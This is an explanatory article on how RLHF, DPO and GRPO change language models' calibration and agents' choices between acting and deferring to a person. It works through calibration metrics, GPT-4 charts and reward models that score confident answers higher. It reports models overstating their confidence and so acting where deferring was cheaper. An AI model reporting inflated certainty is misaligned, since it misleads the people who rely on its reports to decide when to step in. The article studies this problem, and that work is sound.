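# How preference tuning and outcome-based reinforcement learning change language-model agents' confidence and willingness to defer

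## What confidence, calibration and deferral mean for a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to tools and letting it take many steps towards a goal, such as fixing a bug or processing a loan application. At each step, the agent can carry out its chosen action or defer by pausing, asking, or handing the decision to a person or another system. To defer well, the agent needs a usable estimate of how likely the action is to be right, and it must act on that estimate.

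The training that makes a text predictor into an assistant can disturb both, and developers rarely publish the numbers that would show it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked through the public reports for nine recent model releases, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among them. They found results on dozens of benchmarks and no measure of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. (They offer the review as an illustration and allow that they may have missed isolated cases.)

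### How the training works

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a *base model*. The network reads a large amount of text, and at each position its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. If a passage continues with "blue" seven times in ten, the best forecast for "blue" is 0.7. Pretraining therefore pushes a base model towards calibration about which text comes next, not about which claims are true. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, illustrate the difference with a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want the model to represent how common the belief is, but certainly does not want it to assert the belief in half of its answers.

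Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it usually starts with *instruction tuning*, in which people write good responses to a range of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The scoring is the same as in pretraining, but the text is a narrow set of demonstrations. Contractors state facts they know without hedging, so the model may learn to use the same tone for facts it doesn't know.

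*Preference tuning* trains a model on comparisons between answers rather than on examples to imitate. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. A gap of one point means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the instruction-tuned version. The reward model is an imperfect predictor even of the preferences of the people whose rankings it learns from. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on raters whose judgments were not used in training, the models predicted the preferred answer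 69.6% of the time.

The penalised problem has an exact solution. At the optimum, an answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one, where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a question has two possible answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the reward for the first is one point higher, and β is 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 0.92. That figure reflects the raters' preferences and how weak the penalty is, and the formula doesn't account for how often such answers are right.

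Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to develop direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. DPO trains the language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the other, relative to the starting model. The updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF, so the arithmetic of the two-answer example also applies to it.

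*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* replaces the raters with a check on the final answer, such as whether the number matches or the program runs. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. PPO ordinarily needs an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, and uses their average reward as the baseline. In the version with a 0-or-1 reward, given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

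Suppose 16 of the 64 answers pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A reply of "I don't know" also fails the check, so it gets the same −0.58 as a confident mistake. Expressions of doubt inside a longer answer aren't scored separately, because GRPO, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, assigns the same advantage to every token of a completion. In a right answer, hedges, boasts and reasoning all get +1.73.

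### Three different things called confidence

*Token-level confidence* is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Length alone therefore lowers the score, and researchers often compensate by taking the geometric mean per token. The model computes these probabilities without being asked for its confidence, but many commercial services withhold them.

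*Stated confidence* is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, such as "80%" or "fairly certain". Asking for it takes almost no extra computation and works with any model that produces text. Because the model generates this statement as text, it reflects the same trained habits as the rest of the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a tendency towards high, rounded figures across the studies it surveys.

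*Agreement across samples* requires asking the same question many times. If seven of ten sampled answers name the same city, the agreement is 0.7. Answers that mean the same thing have to be counted together. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, even though the token probability is split between two strings. Asking ten times takes ten times as much compute. The method is also harder to apply to an agent, since two differently worded actions may have the same effect, and an action's effect may change within an hour.

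These measures can differ within a single model. A model may put 0.6 on its answer's tokens, repeat that answer in nine samples of ten, and write "95% sure" underneath. Training can also change one measure without changing the others equally. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples but did not raise the chance that at least one of them was right. The paper interprets this as training making the model more likely to give right answers it could already find. Those two results don't show whether samples also clustered more tightly around wrong answers. A claim that a method "improves confidence" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure.

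### Ten answers, three scores

The table below lists ten hypothetical answers, six right and four wrong, with two columns of confidence scores. The scores vary between 0.6 and 0.9 in one column and are always 0.6 in the other.

| Answer | Outcome | Varied confidence | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
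| 5 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | right | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 0.9 confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with 0.6 confidence and gets 40% right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15, all of it from overconfidence. The result can depend on where the analyst draws the group boundaries, because overconfidence on some answers in a wide group can cancel underconfidence on others.

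The *Brier score* is computed without grouping answers. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. At 0.9 confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81; at 0.6, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The ten answers add up to 2.25, for a score of 0.225. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, like the penalty in pretraining, which makes it a natural candidate for a training reward.

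*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the two answers tie in 10, the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Random confidence scores would give 0.5 on average.

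In the constant column, confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero and the model is perfectly calibrated on average. But every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5 and confidence cannot be used to tell them apart. The Brier score partly reflects this weakness, at 0.24 against 0.225, because it rewards separation as well as calibration.

The varied column is easier to repair than the constant one. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.6 as 0.4 reduces the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.20, and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Relabelling cannot do as much for the constant column because it has only one value to change. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rate AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration because it ignores the size of the confidence values. That seems too harsh for deferral, because a developer with some held-out answers can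 often correct the values afterwards, but a correction that keeps the order of the answers does not improve the ranking.

### When acting costs less than asking

The three scores say nothing about what an agent should do at a given confidence. That depends on costs, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set out the simplest version. Let p be the true chance that the action is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_l the cost of deferring (the labour of the person who takes over). A right action costs nothing, and the person always gets it right. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. Deferring costs c_l for certain. Acting is cheaper when

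(1 − p) × c_w < c_l, which is the same as p > 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which is 0.9 when c_w = 100 and c_l = 10. A model that reports a 0.95 chance of being correct when the true chance is 0.75 will act. Its reported confidence implies an expected loss of 5 from acting, but the true expected loss is 25, compared with 10 for deferring.

A constant bias in a model's confidence has the same effect as shifting the threshold. If a model always overstates its chance of success by 0.2 and applies the 0.9 rule, it acts whenever the true chance exceeds 0.7. The bias does harm only when the true chance is between 0.7 and 0.9, because the model then acts when it should defer. Reporting 0.99 for a true chance of 0.95 is also miscalibrated, but it does no harm because the model would have acted anyway. ECE averages over the whole range of confidence without giving extra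 weight to errors near the threshold, so two models with the same ECE can differ greatly in how much harm their wrong decisions cause.

Discrimination also matters when a model decides whether to defer. If the penalty for an error on the same ten answers stays at 100 but the penalty for deferring rises to 30, the threshold becomes 0.7. The overconfident model, whose confidence varies, then acts five times, with one error, and defers five times, for a total penalty of 250. The perfectly calibrated model, whose confidence is constant and below the threshold, defers all ten times and does worse, with a total of 300. *System Switch* (2026) describes a related effect in models that play a computer game, where a fast model can pass its least confident decisions to a slower one that reasons at length. Choosing which decisions to pass on by confidence beat choosing at random only where confidence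 separated right decisions from wrong ones. It did not do so in two of the models, which were the most accurate of those used without training on the task.

The simple rule assumes that the person is always right, and relaxing that assumption can change whether the model should defer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives the person, or the stronger model that takes over, a probability q of being right. At the last step of a task, the threshold becomes q − c_l/c_w, which equals the simple rule when q is 1. If q is 0.8 in the first example, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.7. The model with a true chance of 0.75 should now act, because deferring would cost 10 for the labour plus 20 for the person's likely mistakes. The threshold is higher earlier in a task, since the agent would still incur the cost of all its remaining steps.

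Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong recipient, which may not be. The same level of confidence can be high enough for opening a file but too low for sending an email, so an agent that uses one fixed threshold for every action will be wrong about one of them.

### A wrong estimate and an ignored one

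The model that reported 0.95 for a true 0.75 failed because its estimate was wrong. Under the same costs, another model could correctly report 0.75 and act anyway, and its expected cost would also be 25. Someone who sees only the actions and their costs cannot tell the two models apart, but they need different repairs. Correcting the first model's probabilities would lead it to defer, whereas the second model's estimate is already correct and the model fails to act on it. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter has to measure confidence separately from the decision and then check whether the decision follows from it.

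Training can change either a model's calibration or its deferral behaviour. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 as evidence that post-training can damage calibration even while accuracy improves. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) reduced by 59% to 87% the points that models lost through bad choices about consulting an expert, while the models' ECE changed by no more than 0.034.

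The evidence often does not show whether tuning changed a model's estimates of its own uncertainty or how it acts on them. Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" when uncertain. The preference-tuned models tended to give true but uninformative replies rather than confident falsehoods, and GPT-3 was worse at this. Tuning may have improved the models' estimates, or it may only have made them better at following an instruction to be careful, and ratings of the replies cannot show which.

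Miscalibration and a badly set threshold can also cancel out. Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of 100 and deferring causes a loss of 10, so a model should act only when its true chance of being right exceeds 0.9. A model that overstates every probability by 0.08 but acts only above a reported 0.98 follows exactly this rule. If we fix only its calibration, it will start deferring on actions with a true chance of 0.95, losing 10 each time to avoid an expected loss of 5.

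## GPT-4 before and after post-training: what preference tuning does to token probabilities

The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) comparing the base and post-trained models on the same set of questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model, about ten times as large.

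### What OpenAI measured

The questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, and the model answers with a letter, A to D. OpenAI took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. Letters work well for measuring this token-level confidence because each one is a single token with no alternative wordings.

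The charts include the probabilities of all four answer letters, not just the model's top choice, so each question contributes four data points. OpenAI sorted the probabilities into bins and plotted the share of correct letters in each bin.

Averaging over all four letters understates the calibration error for the chosen answer. Suppose a model always puts 0.95 on one letter, splits the remaining 0.05 evenly among the other three, and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence in the chosen letter is 0.15 too high. Each of the other letters gets about 0.017 and is correct about 6.7% of the time, a gap of 0.05. The average gap over all four letters is 0.075. If OpenAI computed the ECE from the bins in the chart, an ECE of 0.074 is therefore compatible with GPT-4 being overconfident by about 0.15 in the answers it would give.

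Post-training made GPT-4's token probabilities less reliable without making its answers less accurate. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried, and the post-trained version did much better on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

The caption doesn't specify which MMLU questions are in the subset, how many there are or what the prompt was, and OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the details of its training method. The post-trained chart is labeled "ppo", the name of the usual RLHF algorithm, but GPT-4's post-training also included supervised examples and a set of GPT-4 classifiers that scored refusals against a written rubric. OpenAI published no chart for any stage in between, so readers can't tell from these two charts which step of post-training made calibration worse.

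### How a reward sharpens a distribution

RLHF is an obvious suspect, because its mathematics predicts overconfidence. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

E_π[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model's distribution over answers, π is the new one, r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

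The previous section gave the solution to this problem without deriving it. To see why it holds, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute that into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the starting model and the rewards. The optimum is therefore π equal to π*, where the remaining divergence is zero.

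When there are two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the preferred one by exp(reward gap/β). Suppose the starting model gives 70% to one answer and 30% to the other, the first answer's reward is one point higher, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the first answer's odds by e², or about 7.39, which raises them from 2.33 to 17.2 and its probability to about 94.5%. If the starting model was calibrated, the first answer is still right on only 70% of such questions, so the new probability is about 24.5 points too high. If β were 0.1, the first answer's probability would be more than 99.99%.

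The most likely answer is the same before and after tuning, so a model that always gives it is exactly as accurate as before. This is consistent with GPT-4's steady exam results. But accuracy falls when the raters prefer the wrong answer. If the reward gap in the example favours the second answer instead, the split goes from 70/30 to about 24/76.

The formula describes an optimum that real training may not reach, and it covers only the prompts used in training. If few of those prompts ask for a bare letter, the sharpening on MMLU must have carried over from other kinds of answers, and the formula doesn't tell us how much of it would. (Reward models may also favour confident wording for its own sake, which is a separate effect.)

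### What a temperature can repair

A model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature, T, changes how concentrated the probabilities are, and a temperature above 1 spreads them more evenly. When there are two possible answers, dividing the logits by T also divides the logarithm of the odds by T.

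In the example, tuning raised the log-odds from 0.85 to 2.85, so a temperature of about 3.4 restores the 70/30 split exactly. Other questions may need a different temperature. The table below shows three questions with the same reward gap of 1 and β of 0.5.

| Probability before tuning | After tuning | Temperature that restores it | Probability after a shared temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
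| 0.55 | 0.90 | 11.0 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 0.945 | 3.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 1.9 | 0.84 |

A shared temperature of 2.5 reduces the average error from 0.23 to 0.09, but leaves the model too confident on the hardest question and not confident enough on the easiest.

A single temperature can undo the effect of tuning on every question only if the reward gap is proportional to the starting log-odds. If the gap is always k times the log-odds, tuning multiplies the log-odds by 1 + k/β, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature, and a temperature of 1 + k/β reverses it. The gap could be roughly proportional if raters agree most strongly on the questions that are also easy for the model. No temperature can correct a question where raters preferred the wrong answer, because dividing the logits by a positive number never changes their order.

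The year before GPT-4 was released, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried this repair on models from the AI company Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They mostly studied base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and more so when the prompt included a few solved examples. They also tested a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration appeared very poor, but using the same temperature of 2.5 on three evaluations largely fixed it.

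That is what we should expect if RLHF acts mostly like a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues note that in earlier tests for gender bias, RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. But they describe their own test as a quick experiment and report calibration curves rather than error figures. They also warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

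Their base-model results also suggest that a calibration error of 0.007 won't hold in every setting. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. A base model's calibration depends partly on the question format, and lettered options are a favourable format.

### Why the measurements disagree

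After GPT-4, two groups tested the effect on open models and reached different conclusions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The chat version's log-probabilities were generally worse calibrated, and they were also less useful for identifying which answers to withhold.

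In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead trained LLaMA-7B, a smaller and older Meta model, one stage at a time. They measured its calibration on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse. Subsequent reinforcement learning did not make it significantly worse still, even after three passes through the data.

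| Model | Starting point | End point | Confidence measure | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | base | fully post-trained | probabilities of all four letters | ECE up from 0.007 to 0.074 |
| Anthropic's models | base | after RLHF | probabilities of the answer options | very poor, largely repaired by T = 2.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | base | chat version | log-probabilities of answers | generally worse |
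| LLaMA-7B | instruction-tuned | after PPO | probability of the top prediction | no significant change |

The results disagree mostly because the studies started from different models. Llama-2-70B-Chat had been through both instruction tuning and RLHF, so comparing it with its base model measures their combined effect, as the GPT-4 charts do. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF on a model whose calibration was already damaged. All of these results can be true if instruction tuning causes most of the damage to calibration.

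But Zhu and colleagues' finding that RLHF had a mild effect on calibration is weaker evidence than it looks. To save computing power, they ran the reinforcement learning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their own instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA kept calibration much closer to the base model's than full training did, so LoRA may partly explain the mild effect of RLHF. The rankings used to train the reward model also came from GPT-4 rather than from people. A fairer test would run full PPO training from both the base model and the instruction-tuned one, neither of which they did.

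Differences in how the two groups measured confidence explain less of the disagreement between their results. Zhu and colleagues scored only the top prediction, in ten bins of equal width, while OpenAI plotted all four answer letters, so the sizes of the errors are not comparable. But both groups used MMLU and token probabilities, and the choice of bins is unlikely to turn a tenfold increase in error into no change.

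Instruction tuning has no reward to sharpen the distribution, so the harm it does must have another cause. It uses the same penalty as pretraining but different data. Zhu and colleagues trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, and on 11,000 single-turn conversations written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project. They cut the sets to the same size to compare them. Alpaca did more damage, and in almost every run the damage grew with each pass through the data. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, then got worse. This looks like overfitting. A model that has seen the same few thousand responses three times can predict their tokens with near certainty, and this certainty may carry over to questions it hasn't seen. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca did more harm because its responses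 are more alike, though they did not test diversity separately.

For GPT-4, then, both routes to overconfidence remain open. Sharpening by the reward would explain the charts, and so would overfitting to demonstrations.

### Saying "yes" and believing "yes"

One objection to treating any of this as damage is that a model trained to please raters should put nearly all its probability on the best answer, however unsure it is. If one of two possible answers is 70% likely to be right and the other 30%, and a right answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing, always giving the likelier answer earns 0.7 points on average. Giving each answer in proportion to its probability earns only 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

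On this view, the probability of saying "yes" and the probability that "yes" is true are different quantities, and only pretraining makes them match. A base model predicts text, and in a well-formed quiz the text that follows a question is usually the right answer. After preference tuning, the token probabilities describe how the model will respond. The GPT-4 chart would therefore show poor calibration even if the model had kept an accurate estimate of its uncertainty somewhere other than its token probabilities.

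If the objection is correct, we should be able to recover that estimate in another way. A single temperature worked in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment, which is some evidence for this because it means the tuned probabilities still contained most of the information. Tian and colleagues tried a more direct method. They asked chat models to state a probability, using questions with short written answers from three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA. The table gives the ECE for GPT-4.

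| Confidence measure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Agreement, after fitting a temperature | 0.067 | 0.165 | 0.334 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated probability, best of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than sampling in every column, and asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped a lot on the two harder datasets. With one guess, the stated probabilities were also better than sampling at identifying which answers to keep on SciQ and TruthfulQA, and only slightly worse on TriviaQA, so the better calibration didn't come from GPT-4 giving every answer the same safe probability.

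Tian and colleagues estimated the baseline confidence in this table from the share of ten samples that gave the same answer, rather than from token probabilities, which the companies behind the chat models generally withheld. If all ten samples agree, the estimate is exactly 1, and no temperature will lower it. The true token probability might have been 0.97 or 0.9999, and a temperature could have adjusted those two values differently. So the modest gains in the second row don't contradict the successful repair of Anthropic's model.

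The objection also predicts the result of another of their tests. They showed GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI chat model, its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and estimated the probability that the model would reply "True". This probability was worse calibrated than agreement across samples on all three datasets, with an ECE of 0.312 against 0.256 on SciQ, for example. That could happen even if the model's belief were intact, because a model that is 70% sure and has learned to give its best answer will reply "True" nearly every time.

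The results for other models fit less well with the idea that preference tuning leaves the model's estimate intact. For Llama-2-70B-Chat on TriviaQA, switching from agreement to a stated probability cut the ECE from 0.151 to 0.071, but the Brier score after temperature scaling rose from 0.156 to 0.186, which suggests that the stated numbers separated right answers from wrong ones less well. For Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, stated confidence with one guess was worse calibrated than agreement on SciQ and TruthfulQA. Even with four guesses, GPT-4's stated probabilities had a calibration error of nearly 0.2 on TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues reduced this to 0.082 by having GPT-4 choose a phrase such as "likely" and scoring each phrase by its measured accuracy on other questions, which requires a set of questions with known answers. Some of the information survives preference tuning, and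 how much of it can be elicited depends on the model and the prompt.

The objection therefore changes how to interpret the GPT-4 charts more than it changes their practical importance. Overconfident token probabilities don't show that a model has lost the information needed to tell which answers are likely to be right. But a program that uses those probabilities to decide whether an agent should act or ask a person will make the same mistakes whether the overconfidence reflects a false belief or a tendency to give the best answer. The remedy is to recalibrate the probabilities on held-out questions, or to use another measure, before applying a decision threshold.

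### Models of 2025 and 2026

All of these models are old, and newer ones may be better calibrated for reasons unrelated to preference tuning. GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 when *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested both on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at similar confidence were right only 55% of the time. This comparison between generations doesn't show how much calibration either model lost in post-training.

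Extreme confidence was still common in GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) studied systems that pass a question to a more expensive model when a cheaper one has low confidence. GPT-4o's raw confidence was exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini's was 1.0 on 45.7%. Because those GPT-4o Mini answers all have the same score, raw confidence can't be used to decide which of them to check first.

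The paper's recalibration method spreads out the confidence scores near the top of the scale, then fits them to outcomes. With this correction, GPT-4o's ECE on new questions was 0.048 or lower on every benchmark. Rejecting every question with a corrected confidence below 1 − q also brought the error rate on the rest to roughly q or lower. That is nearly enough for a deferral rule, at least on questions like those used for the fitting. But these results don't show that post-training caused the extreme scores, because the comparison did not include the GPT-4o base model.

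*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares a base model with its chat version by asking both the same questions in different wordings, but the model is again Llama 2. The base model was well calibrated on a single wording, and combining answers across wordings did little to improve its calibration. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording. One drawback of post-training may therefore be that a confidence score applies only to one wording of a question.

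Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. A temperature fitted to one format may not suit the other, which complicates calibration for an agent that has to judge both its own plans and a person's suggestions.

The most recent experiment uses Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba whose training ended with GRPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained this model further on the same data in three ways, by imitation (the method used in instruction tuning), by GRPO and by DPO. The data covered seven benchmarks and included versions of the tasks in which the model evaluated its own answers. Imitation gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. The paper concludes that imitation restored the calibration that reinforcement learning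 had degraded.

That seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found that imitation caused the damage. The difference probably comes from the data again. Alpaca teaches a model to reproduce particular responses, whereas the training here included questions about whether an answer was correct and, for the mathematics problems and trivia questions, used the model's own correct solutions. A proper scoring rule applied to the correctness of an answer pushes the model towards the true probability of being right. However, the experiment began with the finished instruct model, so the earlier loss is only inferred from how Qwen3 was trained. The benchmarks were also the ones covered in training, so the repair may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

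None of these works compares a base model from 2025 or 2026 with its own post-trained version. They support the narrower claim that post-trained models still produce token probabilities that need correcting, but they don't show whether the tenfold loss seen in GPT-4 persists in current open models. This would be simple to test on any open model whose developer publishes both versions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks already supply the two things a calibration score requires, a confidence value and a judgment of whether each answer is right.

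Such a test would have to account for changes in accuracy. In the Qwen3 experiment, GRPO made the model more accurate, and *Know When You're Wrong* notes that this narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without correcting the confidence itself. For example, a model that is always 95% confident has an ECE of 0.25 when it gets 70% of answers right and 0.05 when it gets 90% right.

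## Reward models that score confident answers higher

Users rarely see a chat model's token probabilities, but they do read its stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference tuning also inflates stated confidence, and looked for the cause in the reward model. They first compared two pairs of public models, each with an instruction-tuned model and its preference-tuned successor. One successor was trained with PPO and the other with DPO. Every model answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The instruction-tuned models used a range of ratings, while their successors gave mostly high ones.

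### The same answer with two ratings

The main test used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. Leng and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt asking for a confidence rating, and a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the response. High ratings were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ones from 0 to 3. The reward model then scored two copies of the same response that differed only in the rating, so any difference in score came from the rating.

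ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model for PPO training, gave the high-confidence copy of the better response a higher score 97% of the time, which is arguably correct because a good answer warrants some confidence. But it also gave the high-confidence copy of the worse response a higher score 87% of the time. The table shows this result for three models, along with how often each scored the worse response above the better one.

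| Model | High rating preferred, better response | High rating preferred, worse response | Worse response wins, no ratings | Worse response wins when it has the high rating and the better one the low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 97% | 87% | 8% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 97% | 94% | 17% | 52% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 60% | 59% | 25% | 36% |

(Tulu-2-DPO-7B is a language model, but a DPO-trained model implies a reward for any response, through the ratio of its probability to the starting model's.)

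Leng and colleagues tested fifteen models, and all favoured high ratings on both the better and the worse responses. The bias was weaker when they removed the instruction and left only the rating. ArmoRM's preference for high ratings on worse responses fell from 87% to 53%, and two of the fifteen models favoured low ratings on those responses.

Because the bias depends on the instruction, I doubt that it comes only from human raters' preference for confident answers. The instruction describes the rating as confidence in the response's "accuracy or helpfulness", so a reward model may be treating a 9 as evidence that the response is good. According to Leng and colleagues, the data used to train reward models generally contain no such ratings, so the models had little chance to learn that a rating can be wrong. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters penalise admissions of uncertainty.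 That may well be true, but no person compared the two copies in this experiment. The "worse" responses in RewardBench are also not always false, so some of their high ratings may have been deserved.

### How PPO passes the bias on

During PPO, the reward model scores the whole response, including any confidence rating. Suppose a model is equally likely to follow an answer with a 9 or a 6, and the reward is 0.1 higher with the 9. Leng and colleagues set the penalty strength β to 0.05 for Mistral-7B. At the optimum, the odds of writing 9 rise by a factor of e², which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. For Llama-3-8B they set β to 0.01, so the factor is about 22,000. Neither result depends on whether the answer is right. A short training run won't reach the optimum, but it moves the model in the same direction.

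Both models started from instruction-tuned versions and were trained on 20,480 prompts. No prompt asked for a rating in standard PPO, but a quarter of the single-turn prompts did in a second version that used the same kind of uncorrected reward model. Testing both models on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, gave 24 comparisons for each method.

Leng and colleagues describe standard PPO as making calibration worse, but their own figures are mixed. ECE rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13. The falls partly reflect better accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy with reasoning rose from 55% to 74%, and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the two back together recovers the average confidence. Here the sum rises from 98.5%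 to 99.6%. I get a rise in all 24 comparisons, though never by more than 2.3 percentage points. (The sum overstates average confidence if the model is underconfident at some levels.)

Standard PPO raised stated confidence, but it was already far too high before that training. By the same calculation, the instruction-tuned models' stated confidence averaged at least 86% on every dataset, including ones where they got fewer than half the answers right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in three other models. Before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of their responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence was mostly high even for wrong answers. The reward model therefore doesn't explain most of the overconfidence in these experiments.

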